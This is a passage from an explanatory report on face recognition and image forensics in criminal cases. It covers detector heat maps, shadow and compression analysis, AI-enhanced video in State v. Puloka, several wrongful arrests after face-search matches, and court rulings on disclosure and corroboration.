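The detectors were poor. The conventional one was right on about 50% of the images and the guided one on about 60%, so the heat maps often accompanied wrong answers. Participants could have scored 67% by answering "synthetic" every time, which is higher than the average score in any condition. The heat map was also an animation that moved through the maps of ten networks, so it didn't show how any single network had reached its result. The experiment is good evidence that a heat map can't make up for a weak detector, but it didn't test heat maps from a strong one.

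Boyd and colleagues did test accurate verdicts without maps. They invented the verdicts so that 90% were right. Participants who didn't know this figure averaged 63% accuracy, and those who did averaged 65%, although copying every verdict would have given them 90%. People also rejected many correct verdicts in face matching.

The participants were not experts, and the generators date from 2017 to 2021, so the percentages are weak evidence about current images. The heat-map result may hold for longer, because a reviewer who checks the bright area of a map may see only a normal-looking cheek there.

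A detector that explains its results in words could be more useful if it names a defect that somebody can look for, such as an earring missing on one side. But somebody needs to check the text against the image, because a language model can describe defects that aren't there, just as the models in the study by Sony and colleagues described facial features that the photographs didn't show.

### Evidence that an examiner can demonstrate

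With older methods, examiners look for traces that they can point to and an opposing expert can check. Shadows are the easiest to explain. Light travels in straight lines, so a line from the tip of a person's shadow through the top of the head leads to the lamp or the sun. The examiner can draw such lines for several objects in the photograph, and if one source lights the whole scene, they should all meet at one point or run parallel. If the line for one person misses the point where the others meet, someone may have pasted that person in.

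Anyone with a ruler can repeat this check, but it often can't be used. A tightly cropped face may have no usable shadow, and a street at night has many lamps. Soft shadow edges also make the lines uncertain. Consistent shadows don't prove that an image is genuine. Zotovic and colleagues also warn that physical inconsistencies are becoming harder to find as generators improve.

Compression leaves traces that are invisible but countable. A JPEG file stores an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by numbers that it rounds to multiples of a fixed step. Suppose that a camera uses a step of 10, so the stored values are 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and so on. Someone then edits the picture and saves it with a step of 6. The old values move to the nearest multiples of 6:

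| After the first save | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second save | 0 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 48 | 60 |

The values 6, 24, 36 and 54 never appear, although a picture saved only once with a step of 6 would normally contain them. The gaps are less clear in real files because software also rounds the pixels between saves, but an examiner can still plot the values and show them. If the gaps occur everywhere except around one face, that face probably has a different history from the rest of the picture.

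The gaps alone show only that somebody saved the file twice, which is usually innocent. Many apps compress every uploaded photograph, and heavy compression can destroy the earlier traces. An image that has passed through a messaging service and a screenshot may have no traces left to examine.

Zotovic and colleagues prefer this kind of work to detectors for use in court, and they include in it the examination of a file's metadata (its record of the time, place and device) and raw bytes. They argue that file structures change slowly, so two experts can get the same result years apart. This is an advantage, but ordinary metadata is easy to edit, and two experts can agree on a timestamp that somebody has falsified.

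Signed provenance data is meant to solve that problem. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include major technology companies, develops a standard for it. A camera or editing program calculates a short digital fingerprint of the image, records how the image was made, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

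A valid digital signature is strong evidence that the file hasn't changed since a particular device or program signed it. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. A missing signature means little as long as most cameras don't add one and many websites remove them.

A learned detector can be useful even when all of these traces are missing, because it may respond to patterns that no examiner knows how to look for. That is a good reason to run one first. If it flags a probe, an examiner can then look for a trace that would persuade someone who doesn't trust the detector.

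### Sharpened images and *State v. Puloka*

Police may also alter a probe, hoping to improve it. The 32-by-24-pixel face in Grother's slides has 768 pixels. Enlarging it to 112 by 112, the size many networks use, requires 12,544, so software must produce about 16 pixels for every one the camera recorded.

Ordinary enlargement calculates new pixels from their neighbours, which gives a bigger but still blurry face. AI enhancement adds detail that it predicts from other images. This detail is a guess because different patterns can produce the same recorded pixel. For example, if one recorded pixel is the average of four finer ones, a brightness of 50 could come from four values of 50, which might be smooth skin, or from 20, 80, 20 and 80, which might be the edge of an eyebrow. The program has to choose whichever pattern its training makes more likely. A video can contain real additional detail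 spread over several frames, but a program that combines frames may still fill the remaining gaps with predictions.

A Washington State court considered such software in the murder trial of Joshua Puloka, who was accused of shooting five people outside a Seattle bar in 2021, killing three. A bystander had filmed ten seconds of the shooting on a phone, and the unaltered video was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The defence also wanted to show the jury an enhanced version. It argued that Puloka had tried to calm the fight and then fired in self-defence, according to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*.

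The defence expert said the original video was blurred and low in resolution. Quimbee's *State v. Puloka* notes that he had enhanced it with a program from Topaz Labs but had no training in forensic video. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version on March 29, 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge’s AI Video Rejection Evokes Broader Tech Evidence Issues*, he did so because nobody had validated or peer-reviewed the model, it changed pixels by opaque methods, and arguing about its reliability could have required a trial of its own. The program was popular with film-makers, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge looked instead to forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it.

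The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound, and it kept nothing the phone had recorded from the jury. The software's opacity was only part of the problem. Even if Topaz Labs had published all its code, the added pixels would still have been predictions about what the phone might have recorded.

Validation would be more useful than an explanation here. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* argues that most consumer enhancement tools have never been tested against known truth for forensic use. For face searches, the test would be simple. Researchers could take sharp photographs of known people, blur and shrink them, enhance the results, and search a gallery with both the blurred and the enhanced versions. They would then count how often searches with each version find the right person and how often they give a stranger a high score.

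Without such a test, an enhanced probe can make the match itself misleading. If the program adds a strong eyebrow and a candidate has one like it, the similarity score may rise. A faithful heat map would then mark the eyebrow, but the investigator could not tell from the map that the camera never recorded it.

Excluding enhanced video from trials doesn't prevent this, because a probe image used only to generate a lead may never reach a jury. Resch argues in *Digital Parallel Construction* that police increasingly use AI tools to produce leads and that their reports may not mention the processing. A defendant can't challenge undisclosed processing. If the police keep the original frame and record which program they used, a defence expert can at least repeat the search without the enhancement.

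### The right face and the wrong man in Jacksonville

A case in Jacksonville, Florida, shows that a match can be correct and still lead to the wrong arrest. An undercover officer posed as a 13-year-old girl on Skout, a dating app. A man who wanted to meet the girl sent two photographs he had copied from another man's Facebook page. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes the sender as a known sex offender.

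The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the face in FACESNXT, a system with about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photographs. The search matched it to a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager with two children, and officers arrested him. He spent a night in jail before posting bail, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them an infant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, puts his financial loss at $45,000.

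In *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, Webster-Bass (2026) reports that the lead officer relied on the face search instead of investigating fully, but did not act dishonestly. The officer declined to discuss the case. The state attorney's office has not added her to its list of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt, because it generally reserves the list for officers who have been dishonest or arrested, not those who have made mistakes.

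No explanation of the match could have revealed this mistake. The software had found the right face, so a faithful heat map would have marked features that really were the same, and an examiner comparing the images would have reached the same conclusion. More accurate software would have made the match more convincing, and error rates and likelihood ratios would not have helped, because they only concern whether two images show the same person.

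The officer needed to establish a second fact, that the person in the photographs was the person sending them. Leaving aside the chance that the candidate sent someone else's picture,

$$
P(\text{candidate is the sender})=P(\text{face is his})\times P(\text{sender is the person pictured}\mid\text{face is his}).
$$

If the first probability is 99.9% and the second is 60%, the combined probability is about 60%. The 60% is invented, but anyone can copy a photograph from a public profile, and an adult trying to meet a child has an obvious reason to hide his identity. With footage from a shop's camera, the second probability is usually much higher because the camera recorded the person who was there, though being there doesn't prove guilt.

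The photographs would probably have passed most tests of authenticity too. They showed a real person, and a detector that classified them as genuine would have been correct. A valid signature from the camera would have supported the connection to the man who was arrested. The sender's claim that they were pictures of himself was false, but the image files would not necessarily have contained any evidence against it.

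Even an ordinary internet search for other copies of the photographs could have strengthened the mistake. It might have led to the man's own Facebook page, which would look like confirmation unless the officer asked who else could have copied the photographs. Evidence about the sender would have been more useful, such as the app company's records of the phone and internet connection behind the account, or a live video call before the arrest.

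## Arrest records and what police did with unexplained matches

Police arrested the wrong man in the Jacksonville dating-app case although the software had found the right face. In most of the other known wrongful arrests, the software returned someone who only looked like the suspect. Much of the public information about these cases comes from lawsuits, in which the arrested person's lawyers choose what to emphasise, and courts have not yet tested many of their claims. Recent cases include those of Robert Dillon, Jalil Richardson and Angela Lipps, and the police have commented on all three.

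### Robert Dillon and a "93% match"

On November 2, 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police later arrested Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. He is suing the city, the county sheriff and two officers with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations.

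An officer had used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe the search used these photos instead of frames exported from the video. They describe the face as low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, ran the search. The investigator, Scott O'Connell, wrote in his notes that the search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

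The 93% figure was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man. His lawyers allege that the sergeant didn't pass on the other candidates or their scores, have anyone review the result, or warn that it was only a lead. If so, O'Connell had only Dillon's name and score, with no other candidates to compare them with.

O'Connell phoned Dillon, who denied any involvement, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had not followed the conversation with the girl, but she had seen the man several times and called him a regular customer. Two days later, an analyst reported that licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of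 the incident.

The plate search alone is weak evidence, because cameras miss cars and people borrow them, but it is harder to explain how a man who lived 300 miles away could be a regular customer. Dillon's lawyers allege that O'Connell's warrant application left out the plate search, the regular-customer detail, the phone call and the distance to Dillon's home. O'Connell included the 93% figure and the manager's choice, and a judge signed the warrant.

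Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work that day, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*.

Jacksonville Beach police said only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose sergeant ran the search, said a face-recognition hit alone is not probable cause, the reasonable grounds that US law requires for an arrest. He said he would "probably kick" anyone who presented a hit as probable cause out of his office.

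### Jalil Richardson's 86 days in jail

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store parking lot, learned it was stolen and reported it. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and got an "85% match" to Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina.

Accounts differ on which images investigators used. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that they searched with surveillance footage from the parking lot. Biometric Update cites a television report that a deputy matched the footage against a fake Georgia identity card used in the sale. The difference matters because a fake card can carry a photograph of someone other than the person using it.

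The only other investigative step made public is a photo line-up that investigators showed to a witness and the witness's brother. Richardson says nobody contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida. Time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville.

Police arrested him in March 2026. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

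The sheriff's office said its detectives use all available resources and that it is incorrect to assume face recognition was the deciding factor. The line-up may well have influenced the detectives more, but Richardson's photograph was in it because of the face-recognition search.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet. The software returned a social-media photograph of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. News reports on the case give no similarity score. West Fargo's police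 chief described the result as "a potential suspect with similar features" in WDAY Radio's *West Fargo Police Chief clarifies involvement in Lipps case*.

West Fargo police shared the lead with detectives in Fargo, who wrongly assumed that the search had also included the banks' surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, admitted this in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He pointed out that a person who uses a fake ID is not necessarily the person pictured on it. It is unclear whether the card showed Lipps or a lookalike. If it showed Lipps, the software matched the face correctly, as it did in the dating-app case.

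Lipps was arrested in Tennessee on July 14, 2025, and held for 163 days, part of that time also for unrelated probation violations. Her lawyer then produced bank records supporting her claim that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. The detective, prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges "without prejudice", so prosecutors can bring them again.

Lipps is suing the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. Her lawyers allege that no witness from the banks identified her, that she did not look like the woman in the footage, and that Heck failed to corroborate the lead. The city and Heck deny violating her rights, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They say investigators also used other methods, and they deny that Heck presented her as positively identified.

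### How a lookalike contaminates a line-up

In a photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. If police suspect an innocent man because of a phone record, he probably resembles the perpetrator no more than the fillers do, so a witness has no particular reason to pick him. When a witness picks a suspect whom police found this way, the choice is therefore new evidence against him.

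A face search removes this protection because it selects people for looking like the perpetrator. Police then choose fillers who resemble the candidate, since they don't know who the perpetrator is. An innocent candidate will usually look more like the perpetrator than any filler does, and a witness who remembers the perpetrator fairly well may pick the candidate because of that resemblance, as the software did.

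Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the identification. Suppose witnesses pick the perpetrator 70% of the time when he is in the line-up. They pick an innocent suspect who came from a phone record 5% of the time, but an innocent lookalike who came from a face search 50% of the time. The likelihood ratios for the witness's choice are

$$
\frac{0.70}{0.05}=14 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.70}{0.50}=1.4 .
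$$

In the earlier search of ten million people, the match left odds of 1 to 10 that the candidate was the perpetrator. An identification with a ratio of 14 would raise the probability to 58%, but one with a ratio of 1.4 would raise it to only 12%. A detective who treats the weaker identification as if it were the stronger one will greatly overestimate the strength of the case against the candidate.

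Dillon's lawyers make the same argument without numbers. It follows from how searches and line-ups work, but they cite no experiment that measures how often witnesses pick such lookalikes. They report that a witness picked the software's false candidate in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests. This isn't an error rate for line-ups, because police have less reason to arrest a candidate whom the witness rejects, so those cases would rarely be among the known wrongful arrests.

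The procedure may have made a mistaken identification more likely in Dillon's case. The officer showed the manager the six photographs one at a time and then all together, which let her look for the closest face instead of comparing each one with her memory. The warrant application noted that she had picked the same man as the software, as if the two results supported each other.

An officer who compares the two photographs can make the same mistake. Dillon's lawyers say this happened in the cases of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, who were arrested after an officer visually confirmed a false match.

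### Whether an explanation would have prevented the arrests

The table gives a judgement, made with hindsight, of what would probably have prevented each arrest.

| Measure | Dillon | Richardson | Lipps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map of the match | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Better image, or the right one | Possibly | Unclear | Probably |
| Check of the person's whereabouts | Yes, through work records | Yes, through time cards | Yes, through bank records |
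| Enforced rule requiring evidence independent of the face | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A heat map of Dillon's match would probably have shown a real resemblance, since the manager, who knew the suspect's face, also mistook Dillon for him. A warning about the quality of the image might have been more useful. Dillon's lawyers cite OSAC guidance that face-recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and they believe the probe image fell below recognised standards. The other candidates' scores could also have helped, because a score of 93 means little if several other men scored 92.

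O'Connell probably would not have acted on such a warning. If the allegations are true, he already had Dillon's denial, a scar to look for and a plate search that found nothing, and he still applied for the warrant. The original video might have settled the matter by showing whether the suspect had a scar. Footage from a regular customer's earlier visits might have shown his face more clearly, but Dillon's lawyers believe O'Connell never looked for any.

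The most useful explanation in Lipps's case would have been a note stating which picture West Fargo had searched with, which requires ordinary record-keeping rather than explainable AI. The Fargo detectives would have learned from it that nobody had searched with the surveillance pictures, and they could have had an examiner compare Lipps with the woman in them. Lipps's lawyers say the two women differ in face, build and tattoos.

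Police could easily have checked the alibis of Dillon, Richardson and Lipps, who lived hundreds of miles from the crimes and had records showing where they had been. But an innocent person who lives nearby and spent the evening alone is harder to clear, and is therefore less likely to appear on a list of known wrongful arrests.

A rule requiring independent evidence would protect such people better. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, proposes removing the algorithm's suggestion from the file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. None of the evidence made public against Dillon or Richardson would have passed this test, because the line-ups depended on the search. Fargo disputes that it relied on the match alone for Lipps but has admitted mistakes in the investigation. Detroit's police accepted a rule of this kind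 in a 2024 court settlement.

### Police policies and training

Jacksonville Beach had a written policy when O'Connell investigated Dillon. It described search results as "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to act on the agency's own determination of identity, but did not specify what that determination required. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably have thought a line-up was enough, and the passages they quote do not rule that out.

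The Fargo Police Department had no formal policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training when it pursued Lipps. On March 25, 2026, it issued a policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*. Officers now need a supervisor's approval before a search and must record how many leads it produced and what else they did to confirm an identity. A supervisor must also check for independent evidence before the case goes to a prosecutor. Officers may no longer use other police departments' systems. They should also submit every probe image from an incident, which addresses the mistake in Lipps's case.

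The policy sets no minimum image quality. It also does not mention line-ups, so an officer could still count a line-up built around the software's candidate as independent evidence. The policy lists automation bias as a training topic, but the experiments on face matching give little reason to expect that a warning alone will prevent it.

The Government Accountability Office's 2023 figures showed a lack of training among FBI agents. More recent evidence comes from individual departments, such as Fargo's, and doesn't show whether training has improved nationally.

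In Reno, Nevada, an untrained officer explained away evidence against a match. In September 2023, a casino's system identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned, reportedly with 100% certainty. Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in his own name, including a driver's licence with his photograph. The officer, Richard Jager, suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and arrested him on a supervisor's instructions.

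According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened because nothing corroborated the match. The Reno police have no policy on facial recognition. Killinger's lawsuit also alleges thousands of other unlawful arrests based on such matches.

Staff who run searches may not understand how they work either. After a 2015 search with a poor photograph, Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch for selling drugs. Lynch maintained that the match was false. Dillon's lawyers say the analyst testified that she didn't know how the algorithm worked, and that detectives later conceded they had not received photographs of the other possible matches. An explanation of the algorithm might have helped the analyst testify, but the detectives mainly needed to see the other possible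 matches.

### Matches that police did not act on

West Fargo police had the same lead to Lipps as Fargo police but did not seek charges against her. They said they lacked enough evidence to charge anyone for the incident in their city. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that, according to Lipps's lawsuit, a West Fargo police captain called face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort". The two departments were investigating different incidents, so Fargo may have had evidence that West Fargo did not.

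West Fargo's detectives chose to run the search and then declined to treat the match as proof, as the usual policies require. This is a documented example of investigators discounting a match, but it isn't algorithm aversion as psychologists define it. A count of unused matches would not distinguish it from a case where an officer rejects a correct match out of distrust. Researchers would need to know why the officer dropped each lead and whether the lead was correct.

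Police also report successes, though the available figures mostly concern live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Eurasia Review cites a British Home Office figure of 962 arrests associated with the Metropolitan Police's live system in the year to September 2025. In Western Australia, police scanned more than 905,000 faces during a trial and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police published an error rate of 0.0009%, calculated as a share of all faces scanned. The rate that matters to an officer about to stop someone is the share of alerts that were incorrect, which was 3.8%.

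These figures are weak evidence about searches like those for Dillon and Richardson. Police usually use live systems to look for known people they already have grounds to stop, so officers can check a person's identity on the spot. A search with a crime-scene image gives police the name of a possible suspect, but checking identity documents can't show whether that person committed the crime.

### What the count of wrongful arrests leaves out

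The ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by June 2026, including those of Dillon, Richardson and Lipps. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research and advocacy group, put the number at 16 or more. Both figures count only publicly known cases, so they are minimums.

Cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, but his case did not become public until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public only in April 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 and that a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to proceed in November. The ACLU's July 2026 complaint does not name him. Other people may never learn that a face search led to their arrest.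 ACLU lawyer Nate Freed-Wessler has said that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

Nobody can turn the count into an error rate without knowing how many searches American police run and how many arrests follow. British figures show how large the number of searches might be. The Home Office reported more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database, or over 300,000 a year. These searches use different software under different rules, so dividing the American arrests by the British searches would be meaningless. The Home Office figure also doesn't show how many searches produced a correct name.

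The known wrongful arrests are also a poor sample of how investigators treat matches, because they include only matches that somebody acted on. There is usually no public record when a detective rules out a candidate who was in another state, or wrongly dismisses the real perpetrator. The arrests show that some officers rely far too much on face recognition, but they don't show how common this is or whether most officers are too sceptical.

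Fargo's new policy requires a monthly review of every use of face recognition and the outcome of each case. If departments published such reviews, researchers could count the leads that officers dropped as well as those that ended in an arrest.

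## Court rulings and laws on unexplained matches

Police policies that treat a match as a lead are internal rules, and an officer who ignores one does not necessarily break the law. Courts have had to decide for themselves whether a match can justify an arrest, what the defence may learn about the software, and whether a jury may hear about the result. So far they have asked for other evidence, records of the search, or proof that the software is reliable, but have seldom asked why the software gave two faces a high score.

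### Alain Vizcay Osorio and arrest on a match alone

On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and the bank's cameras recorded his face clearly. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, from the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, gives the fullest account of what followed. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still image through face-recognition software, which returned a mugshot of a person named Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded, for unknown reasons, that the profile also belonged to Osorio.

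In the criminal complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools and that the man in it matched the man in the video. He did not mention face recognition. A court issued a warrant, and police arrested Osorio in Florida on January 9, 2025 (ID Tech puts the arrest in 2024). He spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man in the video was at the bank.

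Osorio sued Kilmer, and on November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal district court in eastern Kentucky let the case go ahead. He held that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, does not allow an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The rest of Kilmer's complaint described the crime but not who committed it, so only the match connected Osorio with the bank. Under the Florence police's own policy, a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation, and Meredith thought this should have warned Kilmer.

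Kilmer had asked for judgment on the pleadings, a decision based on the two sides' written claims before anyone presents evidence. ID Tech describes the result as a refusal to dismiss the case, which has much the same effect. At this stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not decide what happened. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may support him.

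Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that no earlier case had forbidden police to rely on face recognition alone. Meredith replied that earlier rulings already barred arrests based on unreliable evidence or recklessly false statements, and that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem even without those rulings. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by and then tells a court that he used investigative tools. Kilmer could still get immunity later if the facts turn out differently.

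The comparison understates the software's reliability, since a random answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, while a face match can be strong evidence. Meredith accepted that the technology is probably more reliable than the toy, but he objected to trusting it without question. According to Diario Judicial, the images in the case showed that Osorio had little in common with the suspect beyond being a Black man with facial hair, so a careful look at the two pictures might have prevented the arrest.

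An appeals court had found no unlawful arrest where an officer failed to check information from an FBI file. Meredith also wrote that failing to check the FBI's work is different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result.

A heat map would not have met his standard, because it describes the same comparison that produced the match. Kilmer needed evidence from outside the software, and the court that issued the warrant needed to know where Osorio's name had come from. Meredith's rule applies no matter how accurate the software is, so even a match with the 1,000 to 1 odds calculated earlier from NEC's benchmark results would need corroboration. That seems sensible, since a detective usually can't tell whether the conditions behind such odds hold.

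### When a line-up counts as corroboration

A similar lawsuit in Detroit failed. In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. They had run gas station video through face-recognition software and put her photograph in a line-up, where the victim picked her. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit, as White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. She found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer who prepared the warrant lacked probable cause. The lawyer said he would appeal.

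The two rulings are compatible, because Kilmer allegedly had only a match, while the Detroit officer also had the victim's line-up identification. But the victim may have picked the suspect only because of the same resemblance that produced the match. If courts accept such an identification as corroboration, officers can satisfy Meredith's rule with a procedure that repeats the software's mistake.

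Detroit has closed this gap through its own rules. In January 2020, its police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after software wrongly linked him to a shop's surveillance footage, as Jones recounts in *The Face of Criminality*. The city paid $300,000 to settle his lawsuit in 2024. According to White, Detroit police no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or based on a line-up generated from a face search. The second restriction probably matters more, because if it had been in force in 2023, the victim's line-up choice could not have supported Woodruff's arrest.

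A settlement sets no precedent for other cities. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

### What police tell the judge who signs a warrant

Osorio's case depended partly on what Kilmer left out of his complaint, and Ohio courts have disagreed about a similar omission. In February 2024, someone shot and killed Blake Story in Cleveland. The killer's face was not visible on video. Six days later, officers watching street cameras noticed a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk. A search of that footage with Clearview AI returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. Police obtained a warrant to search his home and found a gun.

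The warrant application did not mention face recognition, the other people on the list, or Clearview's disclaimer that its results are not admissible in court. In January 2025, Judge Richard McMonagle excluded the evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause by itself.

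An appeals court reversed his decision that September, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. The law review article *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant* says the appeals judges found that police had not violated Tolbert's right to a truthful warrant application. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief from the defence lawyers' association NACDL, shows that the case was on appeal again in April 2026.

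McMonagle's comparison to an anonymous tip is more useful than the Magic 8 Ball comparison, because a tip can be right and police know to check its details before acting. It also suits this case even if the match was correct, because a correct match would show only that Tolbert was the man filmed six days after the murder. Officers connected that man to the killer by judging his build, clothes and walk. As in the Jacksonville dating-app case, no explanation of the match could have tested that step.

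### How a lead avoids scrutiny in *State v. Arteaga*

Prosecutors seldom need to show a jury the face-recognition match. The software names a candidate, a witness picks that person from a line-up, and the witness testifies. No expert then has to defend the software, and the prosecutor can argue that the search is irrelevant. The policy of treating a match as only a lead protects suspects from weak evidence, but it also makes the software less likely to be questioned in court.

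In November 2019, a man with a handgun robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, taking $8,950 and hitting an employee with the gun. Police sent a still image from the surveillance video to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. Police instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department (NYPD), where a detective chose a different still, ran a search and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the store's manager each picked him from a set of six photographs. Arteaga, from Queens, denied the robbery and said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

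His lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search. Prosecutors supplied two: the matched photograph and a list of candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused to order them to hand over the rest. She reasoned that the software had produced "nothing more than a photograph that resembles" the robber, and that the witnesses' identifications had justified the arrest. The prosecution did not plan to mention face recognition at trial, so she saw no need for a hearing on its reliability.

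In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed the trial judge's decision. The judges held that withholding the information about the face-recognition search would violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair proceedings. Arteaga needed it to challenge the witnesses and the investigation, and to argue that somebody else on the software's list of candidates was the robber. The judges also noted that if the software's candidate is innocent, the line-up does not include the perpetrator for the witness to identify.

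The judges did not exclude the identifications, however. Under New Jersey law, the usual question about a line-up is whether the suspect stands out from the fillers, and the judges considered the police's reason for suspecting him irrelevant to that question. They overlooked the fact that face searches put lookalikes into line-ups.

In an earlier firearms case, *State v. Ghigliotty*, the same court ordered a reliability hearing on new software for comparing bullets because the software had led the prosecution's expert to change his mind. Prosecutors had argued that no hearing was needed because he had reached his conclusion with an ordinary microscope. A face search can influence a case even more, since without it the witness might never see the suspect's photograph.

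### From thirteen items to a minimum in *State v. Miles*

In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the *Arteaga* decision in *State v. Tybear Miles*, a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched street footage recorded a few minutes before it, recognised a man as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. An officer searched with the profile picture and reported "a positive match" for Miles. Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend later recognised him in other footage from before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

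The prosecution again argued that the search did not matter. The State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Brief in Support of Motion* claims that the informant's details would have led officers to the same people anyway. The justices unanimously rejected this argument, but also rejected the trial judge's view that every defendant should automatically receive all thirteen items. The table compares the two decisions.

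| Information about the search | *Arteaga* (2023) | *Miles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software | Yes | Yes |
| Error rates | Yes | Yes, including published figures |
| Probe image and any edited versions | Yes | Yes |
| Candidates with ranks and scores | Partly supplied already | Partly supplied already |
| Details of the database | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst's report and qualifications | Yes | Yes |
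| Source code | Yes | Only if the defendant shows a particular need |

The justices expect that a fair trial will require at least this basic information in most cases involving face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey called the decision one of the first of its kind from a state's highest court, The Jersey Vindicator reported.

The few pages that prosecutors had already handed over show the value of simple records. They contain two lists of ten candidates. Five pictures of Miles take the first five places on one list, but he is eighth on the other. Different databases or algorithms might explain the difference, but the officer's phrase "a positive match" gave no sign of it. A defence lawyer can now ask who the seven candidates ranked above him were. It is also unclear who ran the searches, since the State Police said they had no record of a request in the case.

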